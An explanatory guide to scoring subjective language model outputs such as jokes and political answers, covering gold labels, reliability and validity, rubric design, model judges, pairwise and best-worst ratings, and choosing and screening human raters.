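# Scoring subjective language model outputs, such as jokes and political answers, when no correct answer exists

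## Outputs that have no single correct answer

Language models are programs that write text in reply to a request, or prompt. The standard way to evaluate that text is to score many outputs and add up the scores. Scoring is easy for an arithmetic question such as 17 times 24, because the only correct answer is 408.

Someone who doesn't find a joke funny isn't wrong, even if most other people do. In *How funny is ChatGPT?*, the psychologists Gorenz and Schwarz (2024) had an early version of ChatGPT write headlines in the style of *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. Students rated forty headlines, half of them by *The Onion*'s professional writers, and gave the highest ratings to one of ChatGPT's, "Local Man Discovers New Emotion, Still Can't Describe It Properly".

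Political questions raise the same difficulty. OpenAI wrote about 500 test questions for *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). One begins with the claim that the country faces an invasion, followed by "Why don't we use the military to make our borders safer?" A reader can catch a model's errors about the law or the number of border crossings. But the answer also has to accept or dispute the talk of invasion and divide its space between security and people seeking asylum, and no reference book gives the correct division.

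### Known, unverified and missing answers

An evaluator without an answer key may be in one of two quite different situations, which people often confuse with each other and with the ordinary case.

In the ordinary case, each question has a known correct answer. The evaluator writes the answers down in advance, compares each output with them without relying on opinion, and reports the share that match, which is the model's accuracy.

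Sometimes a correct answer exists but nobody has verified it. Suppose a model summarises a 300-page contract and states that the contract has no early-termination clause. The right way to check this claim is to read the contract. Other claims may require a calculation, a measurement, or waiting for an event. When checking is too expensive, evaluators rely on expert opinion, which is a reasonable stopgap as long as they remember that the experts are estimating a fact. If two lawyers disagree about whether the clause exists, at least one of them is wrong, regardless of what a third lawyer thinks.

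The headline has no correct rating, so further checking could not find one. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) identifies two sources of this problem. A task is ambiguous when it gives too little information to fix one interpretation, and vague when it does not show where to draw the line. The paper's example of ambiguity is the question of whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American who knows the word as a fond name for a Green Bay Packers football fan answers no, a Dutch reader who knows it as a slur from the Second World War answers yes, and both are right. Vagueness is the larger problem for the immigration answer, because two people can read it the same way and still disagree about how lopsided an answer must be before it counts as biased.

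Evaluators can sometimes remove most of the ambiguity by adding context, such as the fact that William lives in Wisconsin. Where they can't, suitable methods don't require a single right rating. Evaluators can ask raters to mark every rating they find reasonable, keep the full spread of ratings, or ask only which of two outputs is better.

A prompt with no single correct answer can still have many bad ones. In *Oogiri*, a Japanese comedy game, players improvise funny replies to a prompt. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025), a study based on the game, found that people consistently rated replies unrelated to the prompt as not funny.

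Many real outputs mix these situations. The political economist Andrew Hall, interviewed in the *Washington Post* article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), contrasts the speed of light, which a chatbot can simply state, with political questions, where one takes the facts and has to "add your values on top of them". *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes an answer from one of Alibaba's models that argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Whether executions deter murder is a factual question, though hard to verify, while how much deterrence should count against the chance of redemption is a question of values. An evaluator does best to check the factual claims against sources and score the rest separately, since a single score would not distinguish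 a false statistic from an unwelcome emphasis.

### The terms

An item to be rated consists of an output or a pair of outputs, the prompt, and the rating question. The question is part of the item because rating whether a headline is funny is a different task from rating whether it is cruel. A rater is a person who rates items. A model judge is a language model instructed to rate another model's outputs or its own.

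Raters and model judges usually work from a rubric, a written set of criteria and a rating scale. OpenAI's rubric lists five kinds of political bias, including dismissing the user's viewpoint and covering only one side. A model judge uses it to score each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

A gold label is a single rating that evaluators treat as the correct one for an item. The gold label for 17 times 24 is 408, and no one would dispute it. For the Cheesehead sentence, choosing "no" as the gold label means marking the Dutch reader wrong. OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate the objectivity it wanted, and even those did not score zero on its rubric. They are examples of good answers rather than an answer key.

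### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated ratings of the same item agree. Validity is how far a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, follow the social sciences and link each term to a kind of error. Random error, which raises some ratings and lowers others unpredictably, reduces reliability, while systematic error, which shifts every rating in the same direction, reduces validity.

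A score can be perfectly reliable without measuring what it is meant to measure. Everyone who counts the words in the headline about the new emotion will get ten, but that count doesn't measure how funny the headline is. Nobody would score jokes this way, but milder forms of the mistake are tempting. Guerdan and colleagues imagine instructions that tell raters to label a comment derogatory whenever it contains a word from a fixed list. Every rater would give a comment the same label, but if the list is poor, the labels would be consistently misleading.

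Ratings can be valid even when raters disagree. If twenty people rate how much a headline amused them, some may give it a zero and others a five. Each rating can still be an accurate record of one person's amusement, which is what the raters were asked for. Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, argued that validity is possible without reliability if reliability means only a coefficient, such as the correlation between raters, but not if it means credible evidence for the conclusion someone wants to draw.

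That second answer matters when the score represents more than one person's reaction. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gives the usual rule from psychological testing, that high reliability is necessary for high validity but not sufficient. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that if a measure has a reliability of 0.40, its correlation with even a flawless measure of the same quality cannot be expected to exceed the square root of 0.40, about 0.63. Averaging several ratings raises that ceiling. By the standard Spearman–Brown formula, the mean of *k* ratings that each have reliability *r* has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), so five ratings at 0.40 give an average with reliability 0.77 and a ceiling of about 0.88. Averaging reduces only random error, so it cannot improve a measure such as word count, which gives the same result every time.

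Economists have examined the validity of answers without an answer key for decades. They ask people what a cleaner river is worth to them, and no market price exists to check the replies. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applies the method to language models. Alexander and Kling told six models to advise a household on whether to vote for a water-quality policy at various levels of tax. No one knows the correct value of the policy, but support for it ought to fall as the tax rises. In the first round of tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed this check by voting yes all 600 times, even at $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. Two newer models passed every such test that Alexander and Kling could score, but at the same income their valuations averaged roughly four and six times the human estimates. The tests can show that a model's answers are consistent, but not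 that they are correct.

### Three routes to a score

The most obvious way to score these outputs is to ask people to rate them. Funniness depends on the audience, so the audience's reaction is direct evidence of it. Gorenz and Schwarz chose lay raters over comedy experts for this reason, since comedy is usually meant for a lay public. Hall and two colleagues had more than 10,000 Americans rate the political slant of answers from 24 models, but Harrison reports that surveys of this size cost too much to run regularly.

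Asking a model to rate outputs is cheaper than asking people. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) lists efficiency, scale and repeatability as the reasons organisations adopt model judges. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton had 160 people put questions about the 2026 US midterm elections to their own ChatGPT accounts. Two model judges then rated every answer from −3, favouring the Democratic side, to +3, favouring the Republican side, and the project published preliminary results six days after the last answers came in. But a model's taste may differ from the audience's. In *Cards Against LLMs* (2026), five models picked the funniest card over 9,894 rounds of a party game, and they agreed with one another substantially more than with people, so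 agreement between models is not enough to show that they match human taste.

The last option is to leave out any item that the chosen method cannot rate consistently. The remaining scores are more reliable, but they describe only part of the material, and sometimes a small part. When three evaluators compared 60 pairs of jokes for *HumorGen* (2026), they agreed on 31.7% of them, so keeping only the agreed pairs would have left 19. Evaluators also cannot always leave out subjective items. Guerdan and colleagues point out that many people regard judgements of harm and safety as inherently subjective, and evaluators still have to make them.

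### What an average of ratings means

When a question has a correct answer, as with the contract or the sum, the mean or majority of people's answers can be wrong. If a class of students guessed at 17 times 24 and their guesses averaged 395, the average would be off by 13, because the answer is 408. In the study by Gorenz and Schwarz, students gave ChatGPT's headlines an average rating of 2.37 on a scale from 0 to 6, with a margin of error of about 0.18 either way. More students would have narrowed the margin, but the result would still estimate only the average rating from students like these, because the headlines have no correct rating.

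The result also depends on whether researchers average the scores or count how many students preferred each source, and both are fair ways to report the data. *The Onion*'s headlines averaged 2.49, which was not significantly different from ChatGPT's average. Based on the same ratings, 48.8% of students preferred *The Onion*'s headlines, 36.9% preferred ChatGPT's and 14.3% had no preference.

Changing the raters can have a much larger effect. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalyzed ratings of 1,600 summaries of news articles. A panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers had both rated the summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Each panel's averages were reliable, at 0.71 or above on every quality, but the two panels' averages were almost uncorrelated, at 0.006 to 0.072. The panels also worked under different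 procedures, and Narayanan does not claim to know what caused the split or which panel was right. Still, two valid measures of the same quality could not be so weakly correlated, so at least one panel was consistently measuring something other than the quality it was asked to rate. A model judge that Narayanan tested looks decent when compared with the experts, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.61, but useless when compared with the crowdworkers, with correlations of 0.03 to 0.07.

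Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, a paper on generating jokes, suggest treating gold labels for humour as samples from a distribution of preferences. It seems right to read an average rating the same way. Raters disagree for many reasons. Averaging helps when the reason is carelessness, but when raters genuinely disagree, treating the average as the correct answer produces new errors. In a simulation by Guerdan and colleagues, scoring a model against single gold labels made it look worse than it was, because the scoring counted acceptable answers as failures. The gap between the model's measured and actual performance widened as the share of items with several correct answers grew.

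## Deciding what to measure and writing the rubric

A rater asked "Is this headline funny?" might judge whether it amuses them, whether it would amuse most readers, or whether the writer was trying to make a joke. The answers often differ, since a rater can recognize a bad pun as a joke without finding it funny.

*Position* (2025) treats evaluating generative AI as a measurement problem like those social scientists face, and separates the steps from a word to a score. Evaluators begin with a background concept, such as the various things people mean by "funny". They turn it into a systematized concept, a definition they are prepared to defend, then into an instrument, such as a question with a scale, and finally into measurements. Evaluators can easily skip the definition because they feel they already know what the word means.

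*Don't Take it Personally* (2022) describes how raters labelled texts for HaHackathon, a 2021 competition on detecting humour and offence. Raters first said whether a text was intended to be humorous, based on signs of the genre and regardless of whether they laughed. In a separate question, they rated how funny they found it, and they could also answer "I don't get it". For offence, they said whether the text would offend many people and, separately, whether it hurt them personally.

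A usable definition of "funny" has to specify whose reaction counts, in what setting, and compared with what. Gorenz and Schwarz used students, while the editor of a satirical website would care about its readers. The setting matters because a line that works in a group chat may not be funny in a wedding speech. ChatGPT's average rating would mean little without a comparison, but it is impressive because *The Onion*'s professionals scored barely higher. An evaluator might therefore ask regular readers of satirical news sites to rate a mixture of human and model headlines, using the question "You see this headline on a satirical news site. How funny do you personally find it, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (extremely)?" The next section discusses whether a number or a choice between two headlines works better.

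### Prescriptive and descriptive instructions

The word "personally" in that question makes it about the rater's own view. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls such instructions descriptive and distinguishes them from prescriptive instructions, which have raters apply a written standard whether or not they agree with it.

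They tested both approaches on 200 Twitter posts on which earlier labellers had split two to one. Sixty people, in three groups of twenty, each labelled every post as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a one-sentence definition. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.20 in the descriptive group, 0.78 in the prescriptive group and 0.15 in the control group.

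The control group's result matters because many rubrics for language models consist of a criterion, a line of definition and a scale. People who get such a rubric seem to score by their own opinions. The evaluator then can't present the scores as a survey of opinion, because the raters weren't asked for their opinions, or as a test against a standard, because the rubric barely contained one.

Descriptive ratings let an evaluator report, for example, that 60% of the raters found an answer biased. To extend that result to a wider population, the evaluator needs raters who represent it, and Röttger and colleagues estimate that this takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item. Low agreement is not a defect in such data, although it can be hard to tell a real difference of opinion from a careless rating.

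Prescriptive ratings let the evaluator say whether an answer meets a particular standard that outsiders can read and dispute. They are not evidence of what anyone, including the raters, thinks of the answer. When raters disagree, either a rater made a mistake or the guidelines have a gap.

OpenAI's five kinds of political bias form a prescriptive rubric. Rating amusement calls for descriptive instructions, but applying a publisher's ban on jokes about private individuals calls for prescriptive ones. One rubric can include both if the evaluator reports the results separately.

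### Four forms of rubric

Teachers distinguish holistic rubrics, with one overall judgement, from analytic rubrics, with a separate score for each criterion. Evaluators of language models also use yes/no checklists, either one list for all outputs or a new list for each prompt. The table shows all four forms applied to ChatGPT's headline "Local Man Discovers New Emotion, Still Can't Describe It Properly". The scores are invented, but a reasonable rater could give them.

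| Form | What the rater answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | How funny do you find this headline, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (extremely)? | 4 |
| Separate scores per quality | From 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), rate its originality, surprise, clarity and economy. | 3, 4, 5 and 3 (mean 3.75) |
| Yes/no checklist for any joke | Is it clear without explanation? Does the ending overturn an expectation? Is every word needed? Does it avoid demeaning a group? | Yes, yes, no, yes (3 of 4) |
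| Checklist for this prompt, a headline in the style of *The Onion* | Does it read like a real news headline? Is the event too small or private for the news? Does it keep a straight face? Does it work without an article? | Yes to all (4 of 4) |

The headline loses a point on the general checklist because "Properly" adds nothing. Its perfect score on the last checklist doesn't mean the joke is perfect, since "Local Man Eats Sandwich" would pass at least three of the same four checks. A checklist is a good way to confirm that an output has the parts it should have, but a poor way to judge whether they add up to something funny. The overall score reflects everything the rater responds to, but a writer who gets a 4 doesn't learn what to fix.

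Splitting a quality into separately scored parts does not make the parts easy to rate. In *CLIN* (2026), a study of creativity in short Persian literary texts, five people scored each text on several qualities. The reliability of their average scores ranged from 0.395 for originality to 0.557 for elaboration, which implies only about 0.12 to 0.20 for a single rater by the Spearman–Brown formula. The reliability for overall creativity was 0.489, near the middle of the range for five raters.

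*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared overall scores with separate criteria, using two models from 2024 as judges. On student essays, separate criteria sometimes agreed with human ratings better than an overall score did, and sometimes less well. GPT-4o's overall scores for how well outputs followed instructions had a rank correlation of 0.54 with people's scores. The correlation was 0.46 when GPT-4o instead answered yes/no questions written for each prompt, one per call, and 0.17 when it answered them all in one call. Adding context and three graded examples to the essay rubrics, and judging each criterion in its own call, usually improved GPT-4o's agreement with human ratings.

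Each criterion should cover only one thing, whatever its form. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric scoring, takes this principle from educational testing. A rater who finds a joke clear but unoriginal has no good answer to "Is it clear and original?"

Checklists for individual prompts take the most work, so evaluators often have a model write them. These checklists tend to include unnecessary criteria. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that most samples in an existing collection had at least seven criteria, and that randomly deleting a few before training a judge changed its accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points. In the paper's alternative method, a model compares two answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. It lists the differences, quoting the text for each, and writes criteria that explain the preference. The criteria are kept only if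 a judge using them picks the same winner. A person can do the same for jokes by comparing a good reply with a bad one and writing down what makes it better.

A rubric can also combine a checklist with rating scales. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), model judges marked each of a prompt's explicit requirements as 0, 0.5 or 1. They also rated craft, structure, originality, genre and characterization from 1 to 5, and the checklist did not influence those ratings. This seems the best design for most creative work, since a story can follow every instruction and still be dull.

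### How rubrics behave in use

Small choices in a checklist can matter more than the choice of judge. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had Claude models grade security reports on made-up cloud computing accounts. The researchers had planted every flaw, so they knew which reports were correct. A report had to pass every check. With six checks written by hand, 95.8% of the correct reports passed, but with twelve checks that a model had written for the same accounts, only 4.2% did. No flawed report passed either list, and changing the judge moved the results by only a few points. The model's checks required extras that weren't part of the task, such as advice on fixing the problem, though they weren't worded more harshly. The equivalent for jokes would be a check for wordplay, which many good jokes lack.

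The rule for combining answers also affects how many good outputs pass. If ten checks each wrongly and independently fail 5% of good outputs, only about 60% of good outputs pass all ten. Asgari and colleagues raised one rubric's pass rate for correct reports from 5.6% to 69.4% by allowing a single "no". A model that repeatedly reviewed its own checklist for gaps and ambiguities, starting from the handwritten rubric, added new demands until the share of correct reports that passed had fallen from 97% to 6%.

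Weaker judge models, at least, do not always follow a rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for medical conversations, which should have reversed every verdict. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA, two families of open models. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some of them may have been faulty. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) found a milder version of the problem when it numbered a scale's levels in the opposite order and left their definitions unchanged. Every judge's scores changed, though some changed more than others.

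**Frozen rubrics.** *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes RULERS, a procedure that fixes the interpretation of a rubric once and requires the judge to show its evidence. A model first converts a human-written rubric into a detailed checklist, which stays the same for every text. The judge marks each entry as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites supporting passages. A program checks the citations where it can. Finally, a statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored examples converts the results to the human scale.

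Hong and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large gaps between scores more than small ones. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, agreement with human scores on student essays was 0.46 when the model just read the rubric and gave a score, and 0.71 with RULERS. On summaries, probably the closest of the four test tasks to a matter of taste, agreement rose from 0.33 to 0.40. With two Llama models as judges, a simpler checklist method gave higher agreement on summaries than RULERS.

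Part of the gain comes from calibrating on the 200 examples. With the same calibration, plain scoring reached 0.54 on essays and 0.37 on summaries, so RULERS has a clear advantage on essays but little or none on summaries. Removing either the freezing or the evidence step lowered agreement on all four tasks, but the drops were not much larger than the standard errors.

Requiring judges to quote evidence works better for some criteria than others. A judge can quote "Properly" to show that a headline has an unnecessary word, but can't show that the headline is funny by quoting it. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that freezing a vague rubric doesn't make it clearer.

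Even with a fixed rubric, a judge's verdict on one criterion can depend on which others it considers at the same time, a problem called **rubric interference**. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the verdicts models gave when judging each criterion alone with those they gave when judging the whole list in one pass. For medical conversations, Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study, gave the same verdict both ways on 89% of criteria. But most conversations had many criteria, and all the verdicts matched in only 36% of them. The models repeated at least 98% of their verdicts when rerun, so chance variation was not the cause.

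Longer lists of criteria made the problem worse. When Qwen3-32B scored answers to research questions from 0 to 4 on each criterion, the average gap between the two conditions grew from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. Reordering the list or adding irrelevant criteria also changed verdicts. Extra training reduced the effect, and for one smaller model it raised the share of research answers with fully matching verdicts from 22% to 59%.

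The study treats the verdict a judge gives when it sees a criterion alone as the correct one, which is debatable. On the medical conversations, Qwen3-8B agreed with a stronger reference model slightly more often when it judged criteria together (77% against 73%), while the two larger Qwen models did slightly better judging them alone. Related criteria may supply useful context. Still, a joke's "surprise" score should not depend on whether "originality" comes before it. Judging each criterion in a separate call avoids this but costs more, and an evaluator who can't afford it should at least use the same criteria in the same order throughout.

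**Single yes/no criteria.** Good models judge the factual parts of a checklist about as accurately as people do. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 cases in which a judge decides whether a long research report or record of a coding session meets one criterion. Judges were scored on balanced accuracy, which averages their accuracy on criteria that the output met and on those it failed, so guessing scores 50. The best models reached 94.7 on research and 89.4 on coding, against 94.5 and 90.5 for the human annotators. Judges typically went wrong by accepting partial evidence or inventing requirements. On coding, checking four or five criteria in one call lowered the accuracy of every model tested this way.

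These figures don't apply to questions of taste. Before testing, Peng and colleagues removed criteria that called for subjective preferences or that nobody could settle from the evidence. Two groups of annotators still disagreed on almost a tenth of the labels. RuVerBench supports giving a model checks such as "Does the headline name a real person?", but provides no evidence about how well a model answers questions such as "Is the ending surprising?"

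### Does a detailed rubric narrow what it measures?

The guidelines that raised agreement on hateful posts from 0.20 to 0.78 may have done so by asking raters a narrower question. Similarly, if a humour rubric defines "funny" as "has an unexpected ending", raters will agree much more often, but the score will miss most of what makes people laugh. Test designers call this construct underrepresentation, and *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes ways to compute it. The opposite fault is to score things unrelated to the quality, as the demand for security advice did.

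There is good evidence that judges can agree more without their scores becoming more valid. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five model judges apply the same rubrics. They then had one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, clarify the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, but their agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change (−0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). Rewriting the same number of other, randomly chosen clauses produced slightly better agreement with the experts, though the difference was borderline. On medical conversations and chat dialogues, the clarified rubric had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

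Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had three leading models judge writing tasks. When each model wrote its own rubric, their scores correlated at only about 0.24. Giving the models the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) restored 62% of the total agreement, even though each model still wrote its own criteria. Much of the apparent consensus among judges therefore comes from sharing the same rubric headings.

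These findings show that agreement between raters doesn't prove a rubric is good, but they aren't a reason to write vague rubrics. Vague rubrics often cause disagreement only because raters interpret the question differently. If one rater reports their own amusement and another guesses at the public's reaction, we learn nothing about the joke from the difference between their scores. A descriptive rubric should include details that clarify the question, but not details that decide part of the answer. For example, "Rate how funny you find it, even if you think others would disagree" is clearer than "rate how funny it is" and still allows every opinion, whereas "Give a point for wordplay" decides in advance that wordplay deserves credit. A prescriptive rubric is meant to narrow the range of answers, so evaluators should report its result as "follows our house style" rather than "funny".

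An evaluator can also test for narrowing by comparing rubric scores with overall ratings from people who have never seen the rubric. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) describes a similar check of a nine-part empathy rubric, with models as the raters. Four models gave each of 50 conversations a single overall score without seeing the rubric, and their average correlated at 0.75 with the rubric score. This is encouraging, but human raters would make a stronger test because models may share tastes that people lack.

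The reliability of the overall ratings sets a ceiling on this correlation. The creativity ratings in *CLIN* have a reliability of 0.49, which puts the ceiling at about 0.70. A correlation far below the ceiling suggests that the rubric leaves out something people respond to. The quickest way to find it is to read the outputs that people loved but that scored low on the rubric.

### A pilot with two raters

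The person who writes a rubric will miss most of its ambiguities. A pilot with two raters and thirty items will reveal many of them in an afternoon.

1. Choose thirty items that include clear successes, clear failures and plenty of borderline cases.
2. Have both raters score them separately and note which criterion, and which words in it, decided each score. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that projects usually lose this link between guidelines and ratings.
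3. Go through the notes together, including those on items where the scores match, since two raters can reach the same number for different reasons. Each rater explains what the criterion meant to them before defending a score.
4. Wherever they read a criterion differently, rewrite it and add the item as an example. Where they read it the same way and still disagree, leave a descriptive criterion alone. A prescriptive one needs a clearer rule.
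5. Try the new wording on a few fresh items, then freeze it.

Suppose one rater gives the headline about the new emotion 3 for economy because "Properly" is unnecessary, and the other gives it 5 because ten words is short. They have interpreted "economy" differently, and asking "Could you cut a word without weakening the joke?" instead would prevent that. If they score its surprise 4 and 2, and both were judging whether the ending surprised them, the rubric is working and they have different tastes.

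Thirty items are enough to find common problems. A misreading that affects one item in ten has a 96% chance of turning up at least once, although one that affects one in fifty has only a 45% chance. But thirty items are too few to measure reliability. If the raters agree on 24 of the 30, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 63% to 90%.

The pilot items should stay out of the final results, because the raters have discussed them. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) excluded the 20 training items that its three annotators rated at a calibration meeting. Peng and colleagues also ran a pilot and used the annotators' questions to update the guidelines.

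*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) notes that low agreement among experts may mean that a task is too ambiguous and needs further refinement. But if two raters still read a criterion differently after a second rewrite, it is usually better to delete it and let the overall score reflect what it was meant to measure.

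## Collecting ratings from people

### Choosing the raters

The rubric's definition of a good output usually determines who should rate it. For a satirical headline, the raters might be regular readers of satirical news. When the intended audience is hard to recruit, evaluators often use crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through online marketplaces such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Experts are suited to other questions, such as whether a story is well made by the standards of fiction writers.

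The choice of raters can reverse the result. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared three language models with 28 writers, nearly all from graduate programmes in creative writing, at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. The same writers and 131 lay people from Prolific then chose between human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. When the models were only prompted, the writers preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of comparisons, while the lay judges tended to prefer the AI's. After the models were trained on each author's complete works, even the writers chose the AI's excerpt 62% of the time.

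Lay judges mostly cited flow and clarity, while the writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found a similar division in data from several earlier studies, with lay readers giving more weight to readability and rich vocabulary. It proposes that this division is why studies of AI fiction contradict each other.

Experts tend to agree with one another more than non-experts do. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) found chance-corrected agreement on writing quality of 0.41 among trained writers and 0.08 among general readers. Higher agreement is a reason to use experts, unless the score is supposed to represent the public, because a panel of experts would hide how much the public's tastes differ.

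*The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) describes a planned test, with very little funding, of translation into two varieties of Oshiwambo, a language of Namibia and Angola. Under the plan, five to ten native speakers from a pool of about forty volunteers will rate each item, rather than one or two raters with academic credentials. This seems right for judging whether a sentence reads naturally.

### Scales, pairs and sets of four

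With a numbered scale, people score each output separately. Each person needs to give only forty ratings to cover forty headlines, and this is the only common method that shows whether the headlines are any good. In pairwise comparisons, a headline that nobody finds funny can still win every time if the others are worse.

Ratings on a scale are hard to compare over time because people's standards change. The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the first, the second, "tie" or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed in that time. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average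 of 17.1%. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Individual voters also grew harsher, so a change in who was voting can't explain the whole rise.

A headline that earned a 4 last year might therefore earn a 3 today. To compare scores across months, an evaluator should include the same few old headlines in every round and measure the new ones against them. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this by estimating the drift from other models' votes and subtracting it, which reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

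Raters also agree more with each other when they compare pairs than when they rate items individually. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings both ways. Comparing pairs increased their agreement on the order of the paintings in at least 14 of 15 combinations of painting category and quality judged, with the largest gain for overall quality. Funniness, like overall quality, is a holistic judgement. However, forty headlines make 780 pairs, so raters can usually compare only a sample of them.

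In best-worst scaling, a rater sees four outputs and picks the best and the worst. If A is best and D is worst, those two choices settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving only B against C open. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) gives the usual score, which is the number of times an output was best minus the number of times it was worst, all divided by the number of times it appeared. A headline that appears in ten sets and is best in four and worst in one scores 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) collected 718 such judgements to score how intense the praise in a sentence was, because earlier work had found the method more consistent than direct ratings for fine distinctions. The method suits headlines well, but four long answers about immigration are probably too much for a rater to hold in mind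 at once.

### Ties and "cannot say"

If raters must pick a winner, those with no preference have to guess, which pulls the result towards 50–50. A tie option avoids this, but ties are hard to interpret. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 30–40% of votes in three Arena datasets were draws. Ranking systems usually treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally good. But in these datasets, draws were almost unrelated to the gap between the models' ratings, and were about 35% more likely on the easiest prompts and on the most objective ones. Ranking systems predicted later votes slightly better when they ignored draws.

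Studies differ on where ties are most common. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that ties on Arena were concentrated among closely matched models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found more ties between models that word their answers alike. These results are consistent if a tie often means that the two answers barely differed, either because the models are similar or because the prompt left little room for variety.

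It is best to offer "tie," "both are bad" and "cannot say" as separate answers. Raters can use "both are bad" to report that neither joke worked, which "tie" does not show. "Cannot say" is for a rater who doesn't know the politician in the headline, and the evaluator should treat it as a missing rating, not a middling one. A form can also record how strong a preference is. Reviewers for *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* compared two stories by rating either one "clearly better" or "slightly better," or by choosing a tie. They did this once for following the instructions and once for the quality of the writing.

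### Hiding the author and shuffling the order

People who know that a machine wrote a joke may base their rating on their opinion of the machine instead of on the joke. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' evaluations of language models followed what they had been led to expect more than how well the models performed. The study's raters therefore scored the users' finished work without seeing the model's name, what the user had been told about it, or the scores from a model judge.

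Raters may still recognize a chatbot's output after its name is removed, because a headline may be in bold type or follow an introduction such as "Here's one in the style of *The Onion*:". Evaluators who want ratings of only the joke should strip such traces from all the outputs, but those who want ratings of the whole reply should leave them in and accept that some raters will guess the source. Asking raters at the end which outputs they thought a machine wrote will show how well the blinding worked.

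A mediocre headline looks better after three bad ones, so each rater should get the items in a different random order. When raters compare outputs in pairs, each output should appear first about half the time. People who rate the same items twice may remember their first answers. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had the same people rate the same outputs on several scales, so it left about a week or more between sessions and reshuffled the items each time.

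### Catching inattention without removing dissenters

Some paid raters click through without reading. A common response is to drop the raters who agree least with the others, but this is dangerous unless each item has a correct answer.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filters for removing careless raters on two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified those raters. In one, 19 of the 123 people who rated the safety of chatbot conversations were careless, and in the other, 40 of the 207 Mechanical Turk workers who gave opinions about their work were. The filters often removed honest people with unusual opinions instead. On the survey of workers, no filter classified raters more accurately than treating everyone as honest. Once a filter had removed more than about 5% of raters, the average ratings moved away from those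 of the honest raters.

The filters failed partly because they flag erratic answers. Most careless raters gave answers that resembled other raters' answers, and the few who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. A rater who marks every conversation "safe" will agree fairly often with the majority, which usually chooses "safe" too.

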